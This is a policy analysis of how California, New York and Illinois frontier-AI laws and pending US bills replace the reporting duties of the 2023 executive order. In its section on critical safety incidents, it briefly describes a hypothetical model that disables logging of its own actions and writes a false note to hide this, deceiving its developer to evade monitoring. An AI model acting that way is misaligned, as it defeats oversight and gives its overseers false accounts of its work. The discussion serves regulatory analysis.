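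Enforcement gives companies another reason to be vague. If a company promises to stop work when a model scores above 20% on a certain test, carrying on is clear evidence against it. It is much harder to show that a company has broken a promise to "take appropriate measures". The Future of Life Institute reports that the companies' frameworks have "weak teeth" and sometimes lack numerical thresholds, genuinely independent audits and clear authority over decisions. Revisions can also add substance, as in version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, which the company's *Frontier Safety* page dates to 17 April 2026. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review on Substack, says this version improves security against insiders and well-resourced non-state actors, but that its new governance section is thin and it relies too much on the company's own judgment.

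The frameworks' vagueness is better evidence of a lack of standards than of a problem with publication. Companies were free to write vaguely before the laws existed, and a confidential framework without required thresholds could be just as vague. The argument that publication leads to blander reports is more convincing for test results, because publication limits how much a company can disclose about them. But nobody outside government can say whether the public gets blander information than BIS did, because the 2024 answers are still secret.

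Governments can also use both methods. Davis Wright Tremaine contrasts California's public disclosures with European ones that go directly to regulators. OpenAI's governance framework is its full framework under SB 53, but only the public summary of its safety and security framework in Europe. New York could move toward using both methods without a new law, since DFS may require developers to send it their frameworks and can consider further reporting duties.

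## Which of the order's reports have no counterpart in state law?

State laws keep a version of the order's reports on safety tests, but they require much less reporting on the earlier stages of a model's development and the computers used to train it. California, New York and Illinois do not require developers to give notice of planned training runs or to report who holds their model weights. They also require no reports on computing clusters or on foreign customers of cloud companies, and they set no deadline for answering officials' questions. The federal rules for cloud-customer reports and quarterly rounds of questions were proposed but never finalized.

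### Notice of planned training runs

All three state laws cover a company from the start of its training run, but none requires it to tell anyone that the run has begun. A large developer's first report to the state on a new model may be a summary of the risks from using it internally, which it would submit only after the model exists.

New York and Illinois come slightly closer to advance notice than California because they require developers to register. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the enrolled text from the Illinois General Assembly both bar a large frontier developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement from 1 January 2027. The statement gives the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts. The state learns from a first filing that the company works on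 frontier models, but the filing need not mention any particular model, and another training run does not in itself require a new one.

New York's law also applies only to models with some connection to the state. The *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026), from the data policy think tank Future of Privacy Forum, notes that SB 53 has no such explicit limit. A company that trains a model entirely in Texas may therefore have no duties under New York's law for that model until it offers the model in New York.

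California's vetoed SB 1047 would have required a developer to publish a redacted safety protocol and send it to the Attorney General before starting to train a covered model. The Attorney General could have guessed from a developer's first protocol that a training run was coming, but would not necessarily have learned its size or date.

The federal proposal would have revealed more. Suppose a company planned to start a very large training run on 10 October. Under the schedule proposed by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the company's 15 April notice would have had to cover everything planned until 15 October, so BIS would have known almost six months ahead. If BIS had sent questions the same week, the answers would have been due by late May, more than four months before the start.

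If those answers showed weak protection against intruders, the government could have warned the company, before the new model had any weights to steal, about hackers known to target AI developers. Federal testers could also have prepared tests for the model. BIS also wanted the information to decide whether to support particular types of model.

Officials could not have used the notice to stop the training run. Developers also would not have had to give notice for models below the compute threshold, including most of the Claude models released this year.

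### Who owns and holds the weights

The frontier AI framework preserves part of the order's duty on weights. In all three states, a large developer must describe and follow its "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights" from unauthorized modification or transfer by insiders or outsiders.

The state requirement is otherwise narrower than the order. The order asked about physical protection, but a developer can meet the state requirement by describing its encryption and access controls without saying who can enter its server rooms. The order also covered the security of the training process, and it is arguable whether the state wording does.

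Developers need not state in the framework who owns the weights or where the copies are. The disclosure statements in New York and Illinois cover ownership of the company. A privately held developer must list everyone who owns at least 5% of it, or did in the past five years. If the developer or its ultimate parent is publicly traded, the list covers only owners of 50% or more.

Developers must also renew the statement when a frontier model changes owners. A renewal could alert the state to a sale, but the statutes do not list the buyer's name or the location of the weights among the statement's contents. The agencies can require more information on their forms, so they could perhaps ask who holds the weights.

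Such a record would be most useful after hackers broke into a cloud company's storage systems. An agency that knew which developers kept weights there could warn them the same day and work out what the hackers might have taken. Under state law, a developer that discovered the theft might not have to report it, because stolen weights generally count as a critical safety incident only if the theft results in death or bodily injury.

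### Computing clusters

None of the three laws covers a company that owns a cluster but trains no frontier model, and none requires frontier developers to report their own clusters.

The closest provision in SB 53 is a plan for a public computing cluster called CalCompute. The law calls for a 14-member consortium to report on the plan by 1 January 2027, including an analysis of public, private and nonprofit cloud infrastructure in the state. This part of the law takes effect only if the legislature funds it, and it does not require any company to supply figures.

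BIS wanted to know how many American companies had the hardware to develop powerful models. It could also have used cluster reports to check developers' training notices. A run above 10^26 operations usually needs a large cluster for weeks, so a list of large clusters shows where such a run could happen. If a cloud company reported a new cluster and no developer reported a run, BIS could have asked who was using the cluster.

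### Foreign customers of cloud companies

The Commerce Department's January 2024 proposal on foreign cloud customers combined identity checks with reports on large training runs. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024) would have required cloud companies to identify an account's "beneficial owners", meaning individuals who exercise substantial control over the customer or own at least 25% of it. Foreign resellers of American cloud computing would have had to do the same.

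No state law tells officials when a foreign customer trains a model on American cloud services or who controls that customer. Suppose a firm in Singapore, controlled by an investor in China, rents thousands of chips through a reseller for two months to train a model. The order's identity check should have revealed the investor, and its training report would have told Commerce about the model. Officials could then have checked the investor for military links and, if necessary, restricted the firm's access to American cloud services.

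California's legislature passed its own "know your customer" requirements in SB 1047. These customer checks resembled the federal proposal but also applied to American customers.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | Commerce proposal, January 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Which customers | Anyone using enough compute to train a covered model | Foreign customers, and accounts with a foreign beneficial owner |
| Identifying details | Identity, payment, email, phone and internet addresses | The same, plus street address and beneficial owners |
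| Use of the computers | Operator asks the business purpose and assesses whether the customer intends to train a covered model | Provider reports the training of certain large models |
| Keeping records | Seven years | At least two years after the account closes or its last use |
| Access for officials | Attorney General, on request | Reports to Commerce; records for law enforcement |
| Cutting customers off | Operator must be able to shut down the customer's training and models promptly | Provider needs procedures for refusing or closing accounts it cannot verify |

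SB 1047 would have replaced only part of the order's cluster reports, because it would not have required operators to report the location or capacity of their clusters. Fines for operators would have started at up to $50,000 and could have reached $10 million for a group of related violations.

The federal identity checks could still return. They rest partly on a January 2021 executive order, which a March 2025 Federal Register notice still cites among the measures against foreign cyberattacks. The same notice records the revocation of the 2023 order, the source of the duty to report model training. AGORA still listed the rule as a proposal in March 2025.

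BIS also issued guidance in 2025 on supplying chips and support to cloud companies. Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* explains that suppliers may need a license if they know the recipient will use the chips or support to train models for companies based in China or certain other countries. Suppliers have to look for warning signs but do not have to send regular reports on customers. National Law Review's *Throwing Away the Toaster* concluded that no American export control would restrict providing cloud computing itself once BIS formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule.

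### Questions with a deadline

Suppose a developer's framework says that only a small group of authorized staff can copy its weights. Under the proposed federal rule, BIS could have asked how many people were in the group, whether any were contractors, and how the company would detect a copy leaving its network. The company would have had 30 days to reply.

A state agency can ask the same questions, but the three laws create no general duty to answer and set no deadline. In New York and Illinois, the disclosure statement must name a contact responsible for "receiving inquiries" from government, plus two backups. California has no such requirement. State attorneys general can investigate suspected violations, but a company does not violate any of these laws by failing to disclose a planned training run.

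New York could probably restore some of the missing reports without a new statute. Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* describes a rulemaking power that the Department of Financial Services (DFS) could plausibly use to ask frontier developers for notice of training runs and the location of model weights, and to set a deadline for answers. A company could object that the examples in the statute, such as copies of frameworks and information after an incident, are less demanding. The power probably does not extend to cloud companies that own clusters but develop no frontier models.

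### Why did the states leave these reports out?

Legislators do not seem to have explained the omissions individually. The best-documented explanation is industry opposition. CSIS reports considerable industry pushback against SB 1047, the only one of the six state bills in its comparison that would have imposed duties on compute providers. It also says that European legislators, even those who wanted the strictest AI rules, never considered such duties.

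The computing-cluster provisions failed with SB 1047, and SB 53 did not restore them. Opposition to those provisions may have kept them out, but this is an inference, since critics and Newsom had several other objections to SB 1047. Copying from California is probably enough to explain why the New York and Illinois laws have the same gaps.

Limits on state power are a weaker explanation for the missing cluster reports. Under the Constitution, courts can strike down state laws that burden interstate commerce excessively, and a California demand for the location of every large cluster in the country would invite a lawsuit. But in 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California law that in effect set rules for pig farms in other states. California's legislature passed SB 1047's cluster duties in 2024, so constitutional doubts evidently did not stop it.

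These limits matter more for reports on foreign customers. Biden's notice to Congress, *Letters to the Speaker of the House and President of the Senate* (2023), invoked the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets a President restrict dealings with foreigners during a declared emergency. States have no such power, and a state law aimed only at foreign customers could interfere with federal foreign policy. SB 1047 avoided this problem by covering all customers. The difference in powers is documented, but its influence on state legislators is an inference.

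The risk of theft, which worried both BIS and the business groups opposed to SB 53, may also have discouraged the states from collecting such sensitive information. However, the business groups were objecting to reports that SB 53 kept. Nobody appears to have documented that the states left out training plans or cluster locations because they lacked secure facilities.

The design of the state laws may also explain the gap, though this too is an inference. California built SB 53 mainly around publication, and companies cannot safely publish their training plans or where they keep their model weights. The state could have collected this information confidentially, as it does the internal-use summaries, but that would have given a larger role to an agency with little experience of AI.

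### How far can public estimates replace the reports?

BIS itself cited Epoch AI's public tracking of large models when it judged how many exceeded its compute threshold in 2024. It already had the answers to its own survey, but they were confidential, which is probably why it used public estimates.

Public sources are most useful for computing clusters. Epoch AI estimates the power capacity of large AI data centers from evidence such as satellite images, permits and company announcements. Construction takes many months, so outsiders may spot a new site before BIS would have received notice of it.

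Turning power into computing capacity requires a guess about the chips inside. Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, performs roughly 10^15 operations a second in typical AI training and uses about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and network. A cluster at the order's threshold of 10^20 operations a second would therefore need:

10^20 ÷ 10^15 = 100,000 chips

100,000 × 1.4 kilowatts = 140 megawatts

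Nvidia's next generation of chips does roughly twice as much computing with the same power, so a 140-megawatt site could be at the threshold or at double it, depending on equipment that satellites can't see. Owners had to report the actual computing capacity to BIS.

Outsiders also cannot tell from power estimates whether a site is training a new model or answering users' questions, who is renting the chips, whether fast links join the site to others so that they can work as one cluster, or when the next training run will start. Epoch's estimates of training compute don't give that date in advance either, because they generally appear only after a developer has announced or released the model. No comparable public source covers the location of weights or the identity of cloud customers, since a company can copy a file or open an account without leaving anything for outsiders to observe.

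## What did the states add that the order lacked?

The 2023 order made developers report their plans, security and test results. It did not require them to report accidents, have an outsider check their answers or protect employees who raised concerns. All three states now require reports of serious incidents and can fine a large developer that breaks its own safety policy. California and Illinois protect some whistleblowers, and Illinois will require yearly audits from 2028.

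| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | SB 315 (Illinois) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if life is in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Who receives the usual reports | Cal OES | DFS | State emergency agency and Attorney General |
| Own whistleblower section | Yes | No | Yes |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | From 2028 |
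| Maximum fine per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Registration of large developers | No | Every two years | Every year |

### What counts as a critical safety incident

The three laws define a critical safety incident in the same words. It is any one of these events:

1. Someone accesses, changes or steals a frontier model's weights without authorization, and this results in death or bodily injury.
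2. A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to elicit it does not count.

Under the first clause, developers don't have to report a theft unless someone is hurt as a result. Suppose hackers copy a model's weights in March and use them in June to attack a hospital, injuring a patient. The developer would not have to report the theft in March, when a warning would be most useful. According to San Francisco Public Press' *California’s New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, SB 53 originally required developers to report such thefts even if nobody was hurt.

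The second clause depends on the definition of catastrophic risk, which requires a foreseeable risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. A fall in a company's share price does not count as damage. It is unclear whether the actual harm must also meet these thresholds. If a model gives expert help with a nerve agent meant for a crowded station, and the attack kills three people, the developer could argue that it has nothing to report because the harm fell well short of the threshold, even though the risk was catastrophic.

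One injury is enough under the third clause, but none of the laws defines "loss of control" or specifies whether it includes a model that escapes a customer's control while the developer could still shut it down.

Only the fourth clause covers events that have not yet caused harm. It might apply if a model doing routine programming for its developer turned off logging of its own actions and wrote a false note to hide this. It would not apply if the model deceived only a customer. The developer must also judge whether the behavior demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk, so two companies could reasonably treat the same event differently.

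New York first considered a much broader definition of a reportable incident. As introduced, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) covered the theft or escape of model weights, critical failures of safety controls, unauthorized use of a model, and a model acting on its own without a user's request. Nobody had to be hurt, but the event had to provide "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". The state would have learned of more near misses, though developers would have had to decide which of many small failures met the test. The March 2026 amendments replaced this definition with California's.

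### Deadlines, recipients and secrecy

The text enacted by the Illinois General Assembly gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. CSIS's June 2026 comparison, however, lists the two states' timetables as basically the same. Governor Hochul's proposed rewrite of New York's RAISE Act included California's 15-day deadline, according to Fox News' *Dem state lawmakers blame Big Tech pressure*, but the final law kept 72 hours.

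The deadlines also run from different moments. Suppose a developer's staff notice odd behavior on 1 March, have enough facts by 3 March to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, and confirm it on 10 March. Illinois counts from the reasonable belief, so the report is due on 6 March. California counts from "discovering" the incident, so the report is due on 18 March if that means reasonable belief, or on 25 March if it means confirmation. New York's text allows 72 hours from a determination that an incident has occurred "or" from a reasonable belief. A company might argue that it can use the later date, 13 March, although that would defeat much of the purpose of a short deadline.

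If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. That authority could be the police or a public safety agency rather than the office that handles AI reports.

The usual incident report can be very short. The developer has to give the date, explain why the event qualifies and describe it in a "short and plain statement". It can amend the report later. This makes a 72-hour deadline easier to meet, but officials may learn little from the first report. Members of the public can also report incidents in all three states.

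Developers' incident reports are exempt from public records laws, but officials will publish anonymized, aggregated information from them once a year, starting on 1 January 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. If a state receives only one or two reports, officials may have to leave out most details to avoid identifying the company.

California and Illinois officials may send the reports to the federal government, but must "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security. New York's office may share reports with other government bodies at its discretion and may, but need not, consider those risks. None of the three laws requires a state to forward reports to the federal government, whereas BIS would have received reports directly under the 2023 order.

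### Who can safely report a concern

LawAI, a research institute on law and AI, argues that whistleblower protection could be particularly useful for AI because often only the people who helped build a model can identify its risks. An employee may know that a company skipped a test or ignored a result, which a regulator could not learn from a published report.

SB 53 specifically protects "covered employees", meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague with authority to investigate. The list does not include journalists or the public. The employees must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has violated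 the law.

SB 53's whistleblower protection covers some models that the rest of the law does not. It applies to risks from any foundation model made by a frontier developer, so an employee could report a danger from a model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. Illinois's whistleblower section covers only dangers from frontier models.

San Francisco Public Press reported that lawmakers narrowed California's whistleblower protection between 2 and 5 September 2025. Earlier drafts had covered contractors, board members and employees outside safety roles. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, a youth-led group that co-sponsored the bill, said companies were worried about trade secrets and about whistleblowers using the protections unfairly.

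The newspaper is also wrong to say that employees are protected only if harm has already occurred or they correctly predict a catastrophe. The California Legislature's text requires reasonable cause to believe that a danger exists, not proof that it will cause harm. The newspaper seems to have read the definition of a critical safety incident as a list of what employees may report, but this part of the law uses it only to determine which employees are covered.

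The limit on job roles is a more serious problem. Suppose an engineer who works on a chatbot's interface discovers that the company skipped a safety test promised in its framework. She is not a covered employee under SB 53, but skipping the test violates that law, and California's general whistleblower law protects employees who report violations. If she instead reports a grave danger that breaks no law, SB 53 does not protect her, though it would protect a safety tester who reported the same danger.

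Once an employee suing under SB 53 shows that her report probably contributed to the company's action against her, the company must show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action anyway. A judge can also order temporary relief while the case continues and award attorney's fees if the employee wins.

Illinois uses the same definition of a covered employee and adds the state emergency agency to the list of recipients. SB 315 also changes the state's general Whistleblower Act to prohibit retaliation for good-faith reports of violations of the new law, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). This change matters because SB 315 itself gives private individuals no right to sue. In both states, large developers must provide an internal channel for anonymous reports, send monthly updates to the person who reported a concern, and usually share the reports with officers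 and directors every quarter.

New York's final law has no whistleblower section. The original bill would have covered contractors, corporate officers and unpaid advisers who worked on the risks of frontier models, and companies would have had to pay a penalty of up to $10,000 to each employee they retaliated against. New York instead relies on an existing state law. According to San Francisco Public Press, that law protects employees who reasonably believe there is a "substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". This is broader than California's specific protection in one respect, because the danger need not be catastrophic. But New York does not require AI companies to set up an anonymous reporting channel.

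### How outside audits disappeared and came back

A California Assembly committee added yearly audits to SB 53 in July 2025, but amendments made on 5 September probably removed them. The California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025) attributes the act's present form to those amendments.

The New York State Senate's March 2025 bill and its first revision would have required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The second revision, which the legislature passed, apparently dropped this requirement. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) lists the requirement as part of the law Hochul signed that December, but its details match the first revision, so it may be describing that version instead.

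The idea came up again on 15 May 2026, when State Senator Andrew Gounardes, the RAISE Act's Senate sponsor, introduced the New York State Senate's *S. 10373* (2026), a bill to add outside verification of compliance.

Six days later, the Illinois Senate voted 52 to 5 to pass SB 315, which included an audit requirement, and the House approved it 110 to 0 on 27 May. The Daily Herald reports that OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill. Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* reports that lawmakers had clarified auditors' qualifications, the contents of an audit and the protection of confidential material in response to concerns from Anthropic, Senate Republicans, the advocacy group Secure AI and the state emergency agency. They also postponed the start from 2027 to 2028.

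### What Illinois's auditors will do

A large frontier developer must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later. The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in frontier model safety. An accounting firm could therefore contract with specialists instead of employing them.

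The developer and its auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and payment may not depend on the audit's result. But the developer still chooses and pays its auditor, and the law does not require it to change auditors periodically. Because there are few large frontier developers, an auditor might depend heavily on one client and hesitate to criticize it.

The audit checks compliance with the part of the law that covers frameworks, transparency reports, internal-use summaries and false statements. It does not cover incident reporting or how companies treat whistleblowers. If a company's framework commits it to testing before every release whether a model could help with biological weapons, the auditor can examine the company's records and unredacted documents to see whether the tests took place. The law does not require the auditor to repeat the tests or judge whether the framework's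 standards are high enough, so a company with a weak framework could follow it and pass.

The developer can make the auditor work on its premises and forbid notes or copies. The auditor must then produce a signed report that states whether the developer substantially complied, explains any material deviations, recommends improvements and assesses the developer's internal controls. The report must also describe the auditor's methods and conflicts of interest.

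Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state emergency agency and the Attorney General. Illinois law appears to entitle officials only to a redacted version, even if they ask for the report. New York's March 2025 bill would have given its Attorney General the full report on request. Illinois also sets no deadline for the auditor to finish, so the first public audit might not appear until well into 2028 or later.

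### Fines and the officials who can seek them

The attorneys general of California, New York and Illinois can sue a large developer that makes a prohibited false statement or fails to publish or submit a required document, report an incident or follow its own framework. The Illinois attorney general can also sue over a missing audit. The fine depends on the severity of the violation.

The maximum fine of $1 million for a first violation is small for companies of this size. A developer with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in that much in about 26 minutes. Fines for several violations could add up, but the laws do not say how to count a failure that continues for months. A company found to have broken its own safety promises might lose more money from customers leaving than from the fine.

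The first version of New York's bill capped the fine for a first violation at 5% of what the developer had spent on computing power to train its frontier models, and the fine for later violations at 15%. For a company that had spent $1 billion, the caps would have been $50 million and $150 million. The first revision replaced the percentages with fixed limits of $10 million and $30 million, and the final law reduced those to $1 million and $3 million.

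The drafts would also have let the Attorney General ask a court to order a company to comply. The final text from the New York State Senate mentions only fines, and so do the corresponding sections in California and Illinois. The attorneys general may have other powers under general business law, but these AI laws do not let them stop a release.

### New York's new office

The original RAISE Act required developers to report to the state's Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services. The final law instead creates an office within the Department of Financial Services (DFS), which Cooley describes as an active regulator with experience with cyber incident reports. Developers pay for the office in shares set by DFS, so its funding depends less on the state's general budget.

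The office will publish a list of the large developers that have registered. After notice and a hearing, it can fine a company $1,000 a day, or $365,000 over a full year, for failing to register or to correct false information. The office has to rely on the Attorney General for larger violations, and the law requires it to consider passing on incident reports and internal-use summaries.

The office's power to write rules, including rules about information after an incident, may matter more than these fines. The office might be able to require companies to follow the short first report with a longer one that explains the cause and what they changed. Illinois copied the registration system and daily fine but not this general rulemaking clause.

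### How BIS could have enforced the order

The states allow fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, while the Defense Production Act capped the fine for willfully refusing to answer the BIS survey at $10,000. But the act also allowed prison sentences, and a company that defied a court order to answer could have been punished for contempt. BIS could also ask for information without first showing that a company had broken a safety rule.

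BIS therefore had a stronger way to get answers and could use it against companies of any size. It is not known to have penalized an AI developer over the survey, so its powers over these companies remained untested. Unlike BIS, the states can enforce the promises in a large company's framework.

### Objections to the new duties

The cost of audits is hard to judge before any have taken place. It will include auditors' fees and the time that safety-testing staff spend explaining their tests to auditors. New York and Illinois also charge developers for the cost of administering their laws. However, the audits and charges apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, for which these costs are probably minor.

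Differences between the states' laws add to the work of complying. Julie Samuels of the industry group Tech:NYC argued for aligning New York's law with California's. But Transformer's *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act into an SB 53 copycat* called an exact copy largely redundant, because the companies already had the same duties in California. The main change would be that a second attorney general could punish violations.

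In practice, a company can easily resolve the conflict over incident deadlines by reporting within 72 hours of having a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, which meets the usual deadline in all three states. Because the definitions match, it can send largely the same report to each of the several offices that must receive one. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) explains that the laws also provide for accepting equivalent federal incident rules.

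A shortage of qualified auditors may be harder to overcome. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that the 2028 start gives the field roughly a year and a half to build expertise. In 2025, California's committee thought the industry needed until 2030. Illinois's schedule is feasible if auditors mainly check whether companies kept their promises, which resembles other compliance work. It would be much less realistic if the law also required them to judge whether a model is safe.

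## What would Congress require, and what would become of the state laws?

As of early December 2026, Congress has not passed a law on what frontier developers must disclose, so the only disclosure duties come from state law. Two House bills by the same pair of sponsors would create federal duties and override most of the state duties. Three senators have negotiated another measure but have not published its text. Under the House bills, developers would again send confidential reports to a federal office, but neither bill would restore the 2023 order's requirements to report planned training runs or computing clusters.

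### Two earlier bills

Representatives Anna Eshoo and Don Beyer, both Democrats, introduced the first bill, the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act, in December 2023, two months after the order. It would have had the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, decide what developers must publish about their models' training data, limitations and performance in tests. The bill covered models by how widely people used them, not by the compute used to train them. It would not have restored any of the order's advance notice, because a model in training has no users. The bill expired with that Congress in January 2025.

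Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced a much stricter bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, in September 2025. The Department of Energy would test models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and developers could not release such a model without taking part. They would have to hand over material the department asked for, including code, training data and model weights. The order had only required developers to report who held the weights and how they were protected. A developer that refused would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. The bill goes beyond the order on test results and weights, but it does not require regular notice of training runs or create a register of clusters.

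### The June 2026 draft

On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) as a discussion draft, a text for public comment before formal introduction. Most of its 269 pages concern other subjects, such as job training and research. The part on frontier models borrows heavily from SB 53. It uses the same compute threshold and would require large developers, again those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, to publish and follow a frontier AI framework. Companies with annual revenue of $50 million or less would not have to make disclosures or report incidents, though the draft's ban on retaliating against whistleblowers has no revenue minimum.

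The draft would have CAISI, a federal body that now tests models only by agreement, receive incident reports and confidential reports on the risks of internal use. It would also establish CAISI in law for three years and authorize $100 million a year for it.

Developers would have 15 days to report an incident, as in California, but would have to report more kinds of incident. These would include any unauthorized access to model weights, even if nobody was hurt, and any "failure of a model's risk-mitigation measures". Read literally, that phrase covers every time a user gets a chatbot to bypass one of its safeguards, which could overwhelm CAISI with trivial reports.

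The draft would also require large developers to hire an "independent verification organization" licensed by CAISI, which would report to CAISI every six months. These organizations would check whether a company kept its promises, as Illinois's auditors will, and would also judge whether the promises were good enough. The standard is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given how likely and how large each is. There is no established method for weighing a small chance of thousands of deaths against a benefit such as faster drug research, so two competent assessors could disagree about the same model.

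The federal whistleblower protection would cover more people than California's, including contractors and former employees in any role, and would let them go to Congress. But it would protect fewer kinds of reports, because it covers only those about violations of federal law on AI. An employee who warned of a grave danger that broke no federal rule would have no claim.

### The FRONTIER Act

After taking comments, the sponsors introduced a shorter bill devoted to frontier models. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that it was introduced on 23 July with six sponsors, three from each party. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations but sorts developers by what they spend as well as what they earn.

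| Tier | June draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | More than 10^26 operations, and more than $50 million in revenue in the previous year | More than 10^26 operations |
| Large | More than $500 million in revenue in the previous year | More than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending, over three years |
| Very large | No such tier | More than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending, over three years |

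The spending test closes one of the gaps in the state laws. A start-up that earned $60 million over three years and spent $1.2 billion on AI would have only the basic duties in California, but it would be a large developer under the bill. A start-up with no revenue would still escape the upper tiers, however much it spent on training.

Reports would go to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. Large developers would publish frameworks, as under state law, but the Under Secretary would have 180 days to write minimum requirements for the frameworks, which could make them somewhat less vague than today's. Developers could still redact what they publish, but they would have to send the Under Secretary the full text, which no state requires. They would also send summaries of the risks from internal use every three months, unless the Under Secretary agreed to another schedule.

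A developer would have to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe that one had occurred. The bill drops the June draft's clause on failed safeguards and restores the states' clause on models that deceive their developers. Theft of weights and loss of control would count as incidents even if they caused no injury. In the earlier example, where weights are stolen in March and used against a hospital in June, the developer would have to tell the government about the theft within days of discovering it.

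The bill also extends the definition of catastrophic risk to a model that gives expert help with a "cyber weapon". The state laws appear not to cover models that help human hackers, but the bill would cover them if the expected harm was large enough.

The bill is weaker than state law on public statements because it prohibits false statements only in transparency reports, while the states' rules also cover what a chief executive tells an interviewer. The bill also has no whistleblower section.

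Large developers would have to hire an auditor every year to check compliance, much as in Illinois. Only very large developers would need a licensed assessor to judge whether their safeguards were adequate. The assessor would report at least every six months, to the company and the Under Secretary at the same time, so the company could not edit the findings first.

Fines would reach $1 million for each day of a violation, so a company that published its framework 30 days late could owe up to $30 million. The US Attorney General and any state attorney general who signed up to receive the reports could also ask a court to order compliance.

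### Emergency orders

Section 8 goes well beyond disclosure. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use on finding that it presented an imminent catastrophic risk. The process would have two stages:

1. A provisional order could follow a preliminary judgment and last up to 45 days. The developer would normally get a chance to fix the problem first, and could ask for a hearing within 10 days of receiving the order.
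2. A final order would require a written finding. It would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only by making a new finding on the facts at that time.

Courts could review final orders, but could hear only constitutional challenges to provisional ones. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and anyone who did so willfully could go to prison for up to 10 years.

The bill would make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. That might have changed the events of June 2026, when the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw two models by sending it a private letter. If the danger described in the letter amounted to such a risk, the department would have had to follow the procedure and publish any final order. But it could have argued that it was only applying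 ordinary export controls to a security flaw, and the bill does not clearly rule out that argument.

### Which of the order's reports would return?

| Element of the 2023 order | June draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Compute trigger | 10^26 operations, with a revenue minimum; no lower figure for biological models | 10^26 operations; no lower figure for biological models |
| Notice of planned training | No | No |
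| Who owns and holds the weights | No, but developers describe their cybersecurity and report thefts | The same, and large developers register and renew when a model changes owner |
| Test results | Published in part; licensed assessors report to CAISI | Published in part; full text to Commerce; assessors report on very large developers |
| Computing clusters | No | No |
| Confidential federal recipient | CAISI | Under Secretary of Commerce |
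| Thresholds an official can update | No, CAISI only makes recommendations | Upward only |

The FRONTIER Act would restore the order's confidential reporting to the Commerce Department. It would also give the department more information on tests than the order did, because it would add outside assessors. The Secretary could halt a training run, but companies would have no duty to announce their runs, so the department would have to learn of a dangerous one from an assessor, an incident report, a quarterly summary or a tip. Assessors would have to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary within 72 hours, but only very large developers would have an assessor.

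The rule for changing the compute threshold also differs from the order's. The Under Secretary could raise the threshold of 10^26 operations by regulation, but only Congress could lower it. That does not suit the present, when Anthropic has trained some of its most capable models with less compute, though it would suit a future in which training at that scale is routine and harmless.

### The Senate draft

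Senate negotiators have discussed a measure whose outline is stricter. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarizes a Reuters report of 11 September that relied on two Senate aides, a lobbyist and another person familiar with the talks. The negotiators are John Thune, the Republican majority leader; Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee; and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat.

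The Senate draft would impose a duty of care, a legal obligation to take precautions against harming others. Developers of the most advanced models would have to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the developer could challenge that decision in federal court. California's SB 1047 and New York's original RAISE Act both contained bans on risky releases, but the states later dropped the bans. The Senate draft would revive the idea at the federal level and override state AI laws.

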